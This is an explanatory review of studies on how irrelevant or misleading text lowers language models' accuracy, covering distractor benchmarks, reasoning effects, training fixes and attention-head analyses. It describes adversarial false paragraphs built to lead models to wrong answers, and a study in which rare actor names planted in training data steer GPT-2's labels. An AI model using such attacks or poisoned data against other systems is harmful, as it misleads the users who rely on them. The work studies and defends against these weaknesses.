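| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
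| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |

The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But memorization alone doesn't determine how well a model handles altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized the same number of riddles, yet Gemini solved far more of the altered ones. The errors also fit a learned response to riddles in general, since about 91 per cent of the wrong answers to altered riddles relied on a trick that the altered riddle didn't contain.

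Looking for a trick is sometimes reasonable. Most questions that sound like riddles have one, and "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" has no obvious literal answer. The researchers accepted some alternative answers for this reason. Ambiguity can greatly affect results on altered tests. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 rerun of a different mathematics test, removing ambiguous questions eliminated most of the drop in scores. Still, people got four-fifths of the altered riddles right, so most were clear enough.

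None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode on the riddles, though one might have helped. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) found that reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary ones on variations of simple problems. But the reasoning models' accuracy still varied a lot between versions with the same structure and difficulty.

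But models don't always return to a published answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from public logic puzzles so that the original solution was only one of several valid ones. Three open models chose it about as often as predicted by a forecast that ignored the published solution. Nobody knows whether those models had seen the puzzles in training.

Famous riddles are also an extreme case of memorisation. All nine models in the riddle study could complete "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost word for word, because it appears widely on the web. People have much less reason to repeat a HANS sentence about a doctor and an actor, so models are less likely to have memorised it. They could still have learned the pattern behind it.

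## Does irrelevant text still mislead current models?

Jia and Liang's distractors have been public since 2017, so current models may have learned to ignore such sentences. Since 2023, researchers have tested models with other kinds of added text, including irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems, false documents, old chat logs and strings of made-up words. Meaningless text now hardly changes the best models' overall scores, but text that resembles the question can still cause large drops, some of which come from flaws in the tests.

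### Irrelevant facts in mathematics problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father twenty years ago with Jessica's, which has no bearing on Jessica's present age of 24. Versions of GPT-3.5 did much worse on problems with these additions. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer.

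*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar test, GSM-NoOp. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Scores fell by up to 65 points, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview lost about 17.

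Some of these errors may be reasonable guesses about what the question meant. Numbers in school problems usually matter, so a reader might assume that Oliver threw away the small kiwis. The 2026 rerun of GSM-Symbolic found that ambiguous questions caused most of the drop it examined.

Later tests in Bangla found the same weakness in newer models. In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) added three kinds of irrelevant fact to two sets of arithmetic problems. One kind gives a number for someone else, such as how many apples a neighbour has. Another gives a different property of the same objects, such as their weight. The third describes an event with no effect on the answer, such as a purchase someone planned and then cancelled. GPT-4.1 and then a native speaker with mathematical training checked that each addition left the answer unchanged.

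Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 76.8 to 54.3 per cent on one set of problems, and Qwen 2.5 3B's fell from 53.7 to 13.0 per cent on the other. Two reasoning models, the 4- and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen 3, lost 14 to 20 percentage points. Numbers about other people caused the most errors. All seven models had 12 billion weights or fewer, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models.

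In *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) report that irrelevant facts also easily misled two much larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Without those facts, both solved at least 80 per cent of the school problems. The prompt asked for an answer with no explanation or steps, which may have made the models easier to mislead.

### False trails through several documents

HotpotQA is a dataset of questions that require information from two paragraphs. For example, one question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving and combat game by Bally Midway. One paragraph identifies the game as *Spy Hunter*, and another names Adam Dawes as the creator of the remake. The model receives these two paragraphs along with eight that aren't needed for the answer.

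Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, replaced some of the eight irrelevant paragraphs with false ones that together pointed to a wrong answer. They split each question into its two steps, changed a detail, and had GPT-4 write a paragraph for each step. For the game question, the false paragraphs describe *Road Blaster*, a 1983 game by Atari, and state that Jonathan Fields remade it in 2003. The question specifies Bally Midway, so the correct answer is still Dawes, but GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields".

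These are the F1 scores before and after the replacement. Longformer is an older model that the researchers fine-tuned on HotpotQA.

| Model | Two false paragraphs, before / after | Four false paragraphs, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 66.1 / 53.9 | 72.7 / 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 / 56.0 | 78.5 / 43.1 |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 / 79.9 | 91.1 / 77.0 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 81.0 / 66.1 | 85.1 / 50.7 |

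GPT-4 lost the least, although the researchers tested it on only 250 questions.

In 2019, Jiang and Bansal misled fine-tuned models with AddDoc, an attack that adds paragraphs sharing many words with the question. Bhuiya and colleagues tried it on three open large language models, and none of their scores fell. Llama 2 13B's score rose slightly, from 50.3 to 51.7. These models can therefore resist AddDoc and still fail on a related trap.

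Under the new attack, the older model, Longformer, lost more when every false paragraph imitated the final step, which contains the answer, as one would expect from a model that matches words. The newer large language models lost more when the false paragraphs covered both steps. GPT-3.5, for instance, lost 24 points in that case and 16 when they covered only the final step.

Most of the false paragraphs followed Jia and Liang's rule that a distractor must not contradict the correct answer. The researchers checked 100 examples in which they had changed a name and found no contradictions. They also checked all 132 examples in which they had changed another kind of word, and discarded 13.

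The human baseline is weaker evidence. Five people answered 49 of the altered questions and averaged 70.6 per cent, or 84.6 when the researchers pooled their answers. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the distractors aren't a problem for people. But nobody answered the same questions without the false text, so the study can't show how much that text lowered their scores. The participants also had an easier task than the models, because they saw only the relevant sentences and chose from four or five answers.

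### NoisyBench

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested newer models on a much wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from eleven datasets. Three require a model to find answers in documents, and three test reasoning in mathematics, science and logic. Another three test for social bias or for signs that a model wants to preserve itself or sees itself as self-aware. In the last two, the model handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline.

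Seven reasoning models from 2025 each answered the questions in four conditions: with no added text, after unrelated documents, after unrelated chat logs, and after text that resembled the question but was supposed to be useless. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of this look-alike text, but the three document datasets already included their own. The added text was usually longer than 12,000 tokens.

These are the average scores for five of the models:

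| Model | No added text | Random documents | Random chat logs | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Look-alike text did the most damage to every model. But the averages exaggerate some of the drops, because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, this is

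n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A single very low score sharply lowers the kind of average the paper uses. Its headline drop of up to 80 per cent comes from the smallest DeepSeek model, which fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Much of that fall is due to the model's score of 0.8 on the shop tasks with look-alike text. Its ordinary average fell by 45 per cent, from 48.5 to 26.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average fell from 80.2 to 57.0, a loss of 23 points, compared with 30 by the paper's average.

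The effect of look-alike text also varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without / with | gpt-oss-120b, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7 / 83.2 | 93.0 / 90.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 84.4 / 69.8 | 78.2 / 73.2 |
| Questions across documents (MultihopRAG) | 84.0 / 33.0 | 77.0 / 72.4 |
| Questions across documents (MuSiQue) | 87.3 / 37.4 | 85.0 / 64.3 |
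| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.0 / 60.5 | 93.0 / 74.4 |
| Customer service for a shop | 74.8 / 25.2 | 67.8 / 25.4 |

The competition problems are much harder than those about Jessica and Oliver, yet these two models lost only 3 to 5 points on them, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0 to 41.4. The irrelevant text here came before the problem instead of inside it, which probably made it easier to ignore.

The two document datasets come closest here to a follow-up of the HotpotQA experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points on each, far more than GPT-4 lost with four false paragraphs. gpt-oss-120b lost only 5 points on one and 21 on the other, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

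Lee and colleagues also turned some models into agents, which work in several steps and can call tools such as a document search or a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models when there was no added text, but worse with any of the three kinds. They suggest that agents rely on whatever their tools return, and that an error in one step carries over into later ones. They also describe agents that kept requesting more documents because of the irrelevant text, which brought in more irrelevant text.

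### Did the look-alike text leave the answer unchanged?

Lee and colleagues adopted a rule similar to Jia and Liang's. Their instructions for writing look-alike text required the original answer to stay correct. A language model then checked each text and rejected any that altered the question or revealed the answer. The check removed 2.7 per cent of the examples.

The checking was weaker than in 2017, when people approved every AddSent sentence. The instructions for the automatic check also describe a distractor as an incorrect answer option. One instruction requires the distractor to be a date if the correct answer is a date, which makes little sense for a document thousands of words long.

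Two of the paper's examples suggest that some texts broke the rule. One question is who has won the most Grammy awards for album of the year. The text before it includes a comment that Taylor Swift has the most wins, with four, and a passage that credits Serban Ghenea, a sound engineer, with five. The text is relevant to the question because a reader has to decide whether engineers count.

The other example comes from BBQ, the social-bias test. Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar have refused to sign a school permission slip, and the question is which of them strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Judging from the model's written reasoning, the added text included a story in which Noor listens to her husband and accepts his view. A person who read that story might also answer "Noor".

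BBQ is especially vulnerable to this problem. The correct answer to its questions is often that the text doesn't give enough information, and any new story about the same people could change that. The BBQ drops with look-alike text are therefore poor evidence that models were distracted. Lee and colleagues cite two of these drops, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5, as evidence that even random text can make a model misbehave, but the model scored 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chat logs.

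Random text caused some genuine errors on BBQ. One model read a set of unrelated documents, then a passage in which a lawyer and a bartender were discussing their careers. When asked which of them had done well in high school, it chose the lawyer, reasoning from the stereotype.

NoisyBench has no human baseline. Reading 12,000 irrelevant tokens before each question would surely tire people, but nobody has measured how many more mistakes they would make.

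### Text with no meaning at all

Random letters can't contradict an answer or suggest another one, so they avoid the problem with look-alike text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) generated 10,000 made-up words of three to eight letters and removed any that resembled common English words. They combined the rest into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each and put one before each test question. In the main experiment, the models answered without writing out any reasoning, or with as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

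GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four datasets. Its accuracy on individual questions changed more, but some questions became harder and others easier, so these changes mostly offset each other.

To measure this, let sᵢ₀ be the probability that a model answers question i correctly with no added text, and sᵢⱼ the probability with text j. With M texts, the average change for question i is

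Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

The *instability* is the average size of these changes over N questions, ignoring whether they are gains or losses:

INS = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

The *worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the questions that suffered most. If m is a tenth of the questions, rounded up, and Δ₍₁₎ to Δ₍ₘ₎ are the m lowest changes, then

WTD = −(1/m) (Δ₍₁₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎)

Suppose a test has ten questions. Adding text lowers a model's accuracy on the first from 90 to 40 per cent, raises it on the second from 30 to 80, and leaves it the same on the other eight. The overall change is (−50 + 50) / 10 = 0 points, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the text had no effect. The instability is (50 + 50) / 10 = 10 points. The worst tenth of the test is the first question, so the worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

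Chance alone produces some instability. A model that gets a question right half the time will rarely get the same number of correct answers in two sets of 20 attempts. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing random samples of the model's answers to questions without added text, then subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the correction reduced measured instability from 4.6 to 2.4 points and worst-tail degradation from 20.6 to 10.0.

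These are the corrected results on MMLU-Pro for six of the eight models, in percentage points except for the first column:

| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Overall change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
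| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that ran without reasoning. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by almost 20 points, the clearest example of gains on some questions canceling losses on others. Losses sometimes outweighed gains, as on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points overall.

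Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect. Other kinds of irrelevant text, including random web pages, also affected GPT-5.4. Earlier questions and answers from the same test caused the most instability.

The questions affected differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Random letters seem to disturb each model differently, whereas AddSent's sentences usually misled several systems. It would be hard to predict from the question alone whether added text would do any harm.

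GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these studies, and none of them covers models released in autumn 2026.

### Why look-alike text does more harm

Random letters don't point a model toward any particular wrong answer. If the model is already unsure, a small disturbance can push it toward the right answer or away from it, so gains and losses in accuracy largely cancel. Some results from Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. The less certain a model was without the added text, the more its accuracy tended to change, although the correlation was only 0.21. Its uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

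Look-alike text can supply a competing answer, such as "Jonathan Fields", and most of the changes it then causes reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that models were less accurate when the added text more closely resembled the question.

Both studies tested one model, gpt-oss-120b, on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Made-up words lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points, random documents by 2.9 and look-alike text by 5.0. The scoring and the amount of reasoning differed, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the studies disagree less than their headline results imply. Most of NoisyBench's largest drops came on tasks such as questions about documents, where the model had to use the supplied text and couldn't ignore all of it, as it can with a science question.

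Irrelevant text can lower scores even when it doesn't suggest a rival answer. Random chat logs lowered gpt-oss-120b's GPQA score by 12.3 points, more than look-alike text did. Chat logs contain other people's requests, which may give the model another task that competes with the question. In customer service for a shop, random chat logs lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 74.8 to 40.0, while random documents lowered it only to 70.4.

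### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering gives a model more chances to notice that a text is irrelevant, but also more chances to be misled by it. The evidence is divided, partly because the studies tested different kinds of text and measured reasoning in different ways.

Reasoning helped with made-up words. Zhang and colleagues tested this most directly by varying the reasoning effort of the same model. Raising the effort from none to low sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4 and brought it close to GPT-5.5. Raising it from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail degradation of either model. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

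The kind of error also changed with reasoning effort. Without reasoning, most of GPT-5.4's new mistakes on MMLU-Pro were calculation errors. At high effort these largely disappeared, but the model still sometimes applied the wrong rule or solved a different problem from the one asked.

In the Bangla arithmetic results, reasoning models also lost less accuracy than most standard models. But they were a newer generation and started from higher scores, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference. They also used about five times as many tokens.

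The NoisyBench results suggest the opposite. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When look-alike text was added, longer answers were less accurate in every model and dataset they examined. Without added text, longer answers were more accurate on some datasets and less accurate on others.

This doesn't show that making a model reason for longer would make it less accurate, because a model confused by a wrong lead may both write more and answer incorrectly. In one example, a model was asked to name the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. It correctly identified Texas, then went through passages about Tennessee, Nevada and Lake Superior before answering "Austin" instead of the correct answer, Fort Davis.

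A study of images provides better evidence that reasoning can do harm. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added true but irrelevant details to charts, diagrams and photographs. People checked all 506 edited images to make sure that the original answers were still correct. The study compared reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had built them:

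| Model | Original image | Image with a distractor | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9–83.4 | 61.3–75.3 | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, ordinary | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, reasoning | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |

Every reasoning model lost more accuracy than its ordinary counterpart. When Sun and colleagues blurred or otherwise degraded the images instead, the two kinds of model were about equally robust, so the reasoning models weren't simply worse at processing images. But the extra training may have changed the models in other ways, and these results may not apply to text. GPT-5, which also reasons, lost only 3.6 points, compared with 7.5 for the older GPT-4o.

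Together, the studies suggest that some reasoning protects a model against meaningless text, mainly by preventing careless slips. More reasoning may not help against text that offers a plausible wrong answer, and could make the model do worse. A better test would vary one model's reasoning effort on look-alike text that people have checked.

### Training models to ignore distractors

Prompting has done little to solve the problem since Shi and colleagues reported some success with it in 2023. When Bhuiya and colleagues told Llama 2 to ignore irrelevant information, the smaller version's performance drop shrank only from 19.4 to 17.3 points, and the larger version's grew. Lee and colleagues found that a prompt designed for long collections of documents rarely helped, and neither did three automatic methods for rewriting prompts or organising the supplied text.

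They then trained three open models on new questions with added text. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce a correct answer and the information that supported it. In reinforcement learning, the models instead tried their own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. A second version added another reward, called RARE, when a model also picked out the useful information from the surrounding text. These are the average scores with look-alike text:

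| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Different prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

RARE did best each time, but it beat the simpler reward by only about 2 points. Fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which new training damages skills a model already had.

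A model can earn an answer-only reward by guessing or remembering a fact, without dealing with the irrelevant text. RARE also rewards part of the reasoning process. The share of answers in which distractors misled the model's reasoning fell during training.

The training set contained the same three kinds of added text as NoisyBench, and Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to write the look-alike text in both. They checked that the questions and documents didn't overlap, but they didn't test the trained models on a new kind of distractor. The models could have learned to recognise this style of text, much as the retrained BiDAF seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence.

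Al Nazi and colleagues avoided this problem by adding no distractors to their training data. They trained Gemma 3 to turn each arithmetic problem into a diagram of its calculation, with every number marked as relevant or irrelevant. A separate program worked out the answer from the relevant numbers. The training problems averaged 0.2 irrelevant numbers each, compared with 2.7 in the altered test problems.

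On one of the two problem sets, irrelevant facts lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 76.8 to 54.3 per cent when it reasoned in ordinary sentences, and from 78.4 to 64.0 per cent after it was trained with the diagrams. Most of this improvement in stability seems to come from the diagram itself. When the researchers asked for a diagram without training the model, its accuracy started lower, at 60.4 per cent, but fell by only 12.7 points. The smaller Gemma 3 4B benefited less and still lost 23 points after training.

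## What happens inside a model when irrelevant text changes its answer?

Test scores show that added text can change a model's answer, but not how. Lee and colleagues found that models attend disproportionately to distractors, especially when they answer wrongly, but this is only a correlation. To find out what causes the errors, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

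### Attention heads and their contributions

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token in its input, and each layer updates the lists by adding to the numbers. One part of the layer works on each token separately and can add associated information, such as facts about Germany to the list for "Germany". The other part consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens.

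To update a token's list, a head gives a weight to each token available to it, and the weights add up to 1. If αₚ is the weight on token p and vₚ is the information the head takes from that token, the head adds this to the list:

o = Σₚ αₚvₚ

The model predicts the next token from the list of numbers at the last position in the prompt. It converts that list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit.

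Because the final list is a sum of everything the layers added, researchers can estimate how much one head contributed to the score for "Berlin". They multiply the head's output, entry by entry, by the numbers the model uses to score "Berlin", and add the results. This measures only the head's direct contribution, which later layers may strengthen or cancel. To learn whether the answer depends on the head, researchers have to block or replace its output.

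### Why "Berlin" loses support

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, used this approach to study irrelevant text. Their running example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The logit for "Berlin" changed as follows when they placed a sentence before it:

| Added sentence | Change in the logit for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
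| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

When the logit for "Berlin" falls by 1.1, its odds against any token whose logit stays the same drop to about a third of what they were (e^−1.1 ≈ 0.33). "Berlin" may still be the most likely answer. It isn't obvious why the sentence about computers lowers the logit, since that sentence doesn't suggest another capital.

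The researchers found little sign that the irrelevant sentence disrupts the model's information about Germany. They measured how strongly the layers associated each subject with its own attributes, and irrelevant text hardly changed the result. The layers also added related information to irrelevant words such as "Computers".

Some heads then copied the content of those words to the last position. To confirm this, the researchers replaced one token's information with another's while keeping the attention weights fixed. The heads' output shifted towards the new token.

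Other heads, in the middle layers, were more selective, giving about 1 per cent of their attention to unrelated text and 19 to 27 per cent to a correct answer in a suitable sentence. Their selectivity didn't remove what other heads had already copied from the unrelated text.

The researchers then searched for heads linked to the loss of support for the right answer. They gave each head this score, averaged over many prompts:

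s = a × max(0, d₀ − d₁)

Here, a is the share of the head's attention that goes to the added text, d₀ is its direct contribution to the right answer without that text, and d₁ is its contribution with it. For example, a head scores 0.06 if 0.3 of its attention goes to the added text and its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The researchers called the highest-scoring heads *intrusion heads*, most of which are in the later layers.

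Without added text, these heads attend mainly to the question and to a marker at the start of the input. A short irrelevant sentence drew 9 to 25 per cent of their attention, depending on the model.

The information that attention heads took from the added sentence about computers promoted related words but had almost no direct effect on the right answer, "Berlin". That answer lost support because the heads contributed less to it from the rest of the prompt. In three of the five models, the largest drop was in what the heads took from the last position itself, perhaps because earlier layers had already altered the representation there.

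### Blocking the intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues first replaced the output of all the middle-layer attention heads at the last position with their output from a run without the irrelevant text. In four models, this recovered 41 to 90 per cent of the logit that the right answer had lost. It also removed 45 to 87 per cent of the benefit from a useful sentence, such as one stating that Berlin is the capital. In the fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement didn't reliably help with long irrelevant passages.

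They then blocked only about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1 per cent of the total, from attending to the added text from the last position. They left out heads that also help to retrieve answers from useful text. Since a head's weights must still add up to 1, blocking some tokens increases the weight on the others. If P is the part of the output that comes from the added text and U is the rest, then the output changes from P + U to

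U / (1 − a)

With a fifth of the attention on the added text, blocking removes P and multiplies U by 1.25.

The researchers chose the heads using short factual prompts, then tested them on four other tasks. They measured the share of lost accuracy that each method recovered:

| Task | Ten heads blocked | Twenty heads blocked | Clean state substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, several irrelevant facts (GSM-DC) | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
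| Arithmetic, one irrelevant sentence (GSM-IC) | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| Questions across documents (HotpotQA) | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Adding eight irrelevant paragraphs lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 68 to 18 per cent. Blocking ten attention heads raised it to 47 per cent. Blocking twenty worked less well, probably because the larger set included some heads that the model needs to process useful text.

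Results varied widely around these averages. With eight irrelevant paragraphs, blocking ten heads raised HotpotQA accuracy by 20 to 34 points, but with four it changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. The PubMedQA figure is also uncertain, since a separate summary in the same paper gives 45 per cent.

Blocking the heads had much less effect on the kind of prompt the researchers had used to find them. In Llama 3.1 8B, irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit by an average of 1.5 to 1.9, but blocking ten heads raised it by less than 0.02. So the pathway traced in the Berlin example may not be the main reason blocking helped on the longer tasks.

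The last column of the table shows a different intervention, in which the researchers ran the model without the distractors, saved the list of numbers at the last position in a late layer, and put it into the run with distractors. This recovered 97.6 per cent of the lost accuracy on average, but it requires the clean input, and anyone who has that can use the clean answer instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, the substitution came at layer 30 of 32, after the model had done nearly all its work on the clean input, so the high recovery is unsurprising and is little evidence of where the damage began.

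Blocking intrusion heads makes the right answer slightly less likely when the added text is useful. In a test with twenty heads chosen to exclude those that retrieve answers, blocking them lowered the right answer's probability by about 1 to 2 per cent. Blocking the retrieval heads instead lowered it by 7 to 17 per cent.

Real prompts often mix useful and irrelevant text. When the researchers combined the two and blocked the intrusion heads from both, the right answer became less likely in three of the five models. The method can't identify which text is irrelevant, so someone has to specify what to block.

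The researchers traced these pathways in five open models released between 2019 and 2024, the largest with about 8 billion weights. The prompts were mostly short factual statements or sentences about who gave something to whom. They also tested the clean-state substitution on models with up to 72 billion weights, but that test doesn't show that larger models have similar intrusion heads.

### Words that gain probability just by appearing

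The added sentence also made its own words more likely as answers. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this *contextual entrainment*, a model's tendency to favour any token that has already appeared in the input. Even a random word has this effect. Placing "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer.

Such words usually start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and entrainment can raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements have a stronger effect than true ones. For example, when the question is about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raises the score for "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raises the score for "Asia".

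A related sentence can also improve a model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that Russia's primary language is Russian, its top answers included "Spanish".

To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave every head an on/off switch. They trained the switches to favour the right answer over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, the trained switches turned off 36 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads.

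On those questions, a distracting sentence raised the distracting answer's average rank among the model's possible next tokens from 1,757th to about 37th. With the 36 heads turned off, that answer ranked only 1,290th. The right answer still ranked first in every condition, so entrainment alone didn't cause errors there. Turning off the heads had little effect on the model's other abilities.

Kukreja and colleagues found none of these 36 entrainment heads among the top 20 intrusion heads in the same model. That is weak evidence that the groups are unrelated, since two random groups of those sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average. Their positions are better evidence of a difference, because 17 of the 20 intrusion heads were in the last third of the layers, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

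Niu and colleagues found different attention heads for different kinds of fact and concluded that each kind has its own set. Zheng and Shi (2026) found more overlap in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They searched for 80 heads using a mixture of 19 kinds of fact. On average, 33 of these were also among the 80 heads found for a single kind, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Turning off the heads found with the mixture increased the right answer's lead over the distractor by more than the irrelevant text had reduced it, and the model largely kept its ability to complete ordinary facts.

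Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that whole sentences also become more likely after appearing in the input. In six models, turning off 2 to 4 per cent of the attention heads roughly halved the effect. This raised average accuracy by 3.8 points when the prompt contained a distracting sentence, but lowered it by 2.3 points when it didn't. The base version of Gemma 2 9B lost 8.7 points without a distractor.

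The intrusion-head findings may not apply to chatbots, because Kukreja and colleagues mainly studied base models. In Liu and Chu's tests, a true but irrelevant statement lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 79.4 to 44.7 per cent. The version trained to follow instructions fell only from 79.2 to 73.0 per cent.

Larger models don't necessarily avoid entrainment. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared models with 111 million to 13 billion weights. False statements raised the distracting word's logit by 9.7 in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest, while the effect of random words grew from 0.8 to 2.0.

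### Has anyone traced the word-overlap shortcut?

Researchers have partly traced the word-overlap shortcut in BERT. In *The Heuristic Core* (2024), Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where sentence pairs that share many words are usually labeled as entailment. They then removed different combinations of attention heads while trying to preserve the model's predictions.

Versions of the model with about half of its parts removed scored within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their HANS scores varied widely. Versions with 70 per cent removed still scored 74 to 76 per cent on MNLI but failed almost all the HANS pairs designed to expose the shortcut.

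Nine heads survived in every version. Four of them linked words that appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis, which is the information a word-overlap rule needs. If these heads only supported the shortcut, removing them should have improved BERT's HANS score. It did the opposite:

| Heads removed from the full model | MNLI | HANS pairs with subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
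| One of the nine (layer 4, head 0) | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three of the nine | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that BERT first learns simple features such as word overlap, then learns to handle harder cases by adding heads that use those features. This makes sense because a model has to match "doctor" across two sentences before it can check whether the doctor's role has changed. Removing the matching step therefore also removes the better method that depends on it.

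Other shortcuts may be easier to remove. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after adding actors' names, each always paired with either a positive or a negative label. Although the names appeared in only about 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, inserting the name paired with negative labels lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 per cent.

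The researchers traced much of this effect to a few attention heads in late layers that favoured a label based only on the actor's name. Turning off such heads weakened the shortcut with little harm to the rest of the task. Unlike word overlap, an actor's name was not something the model needed to judge a review.

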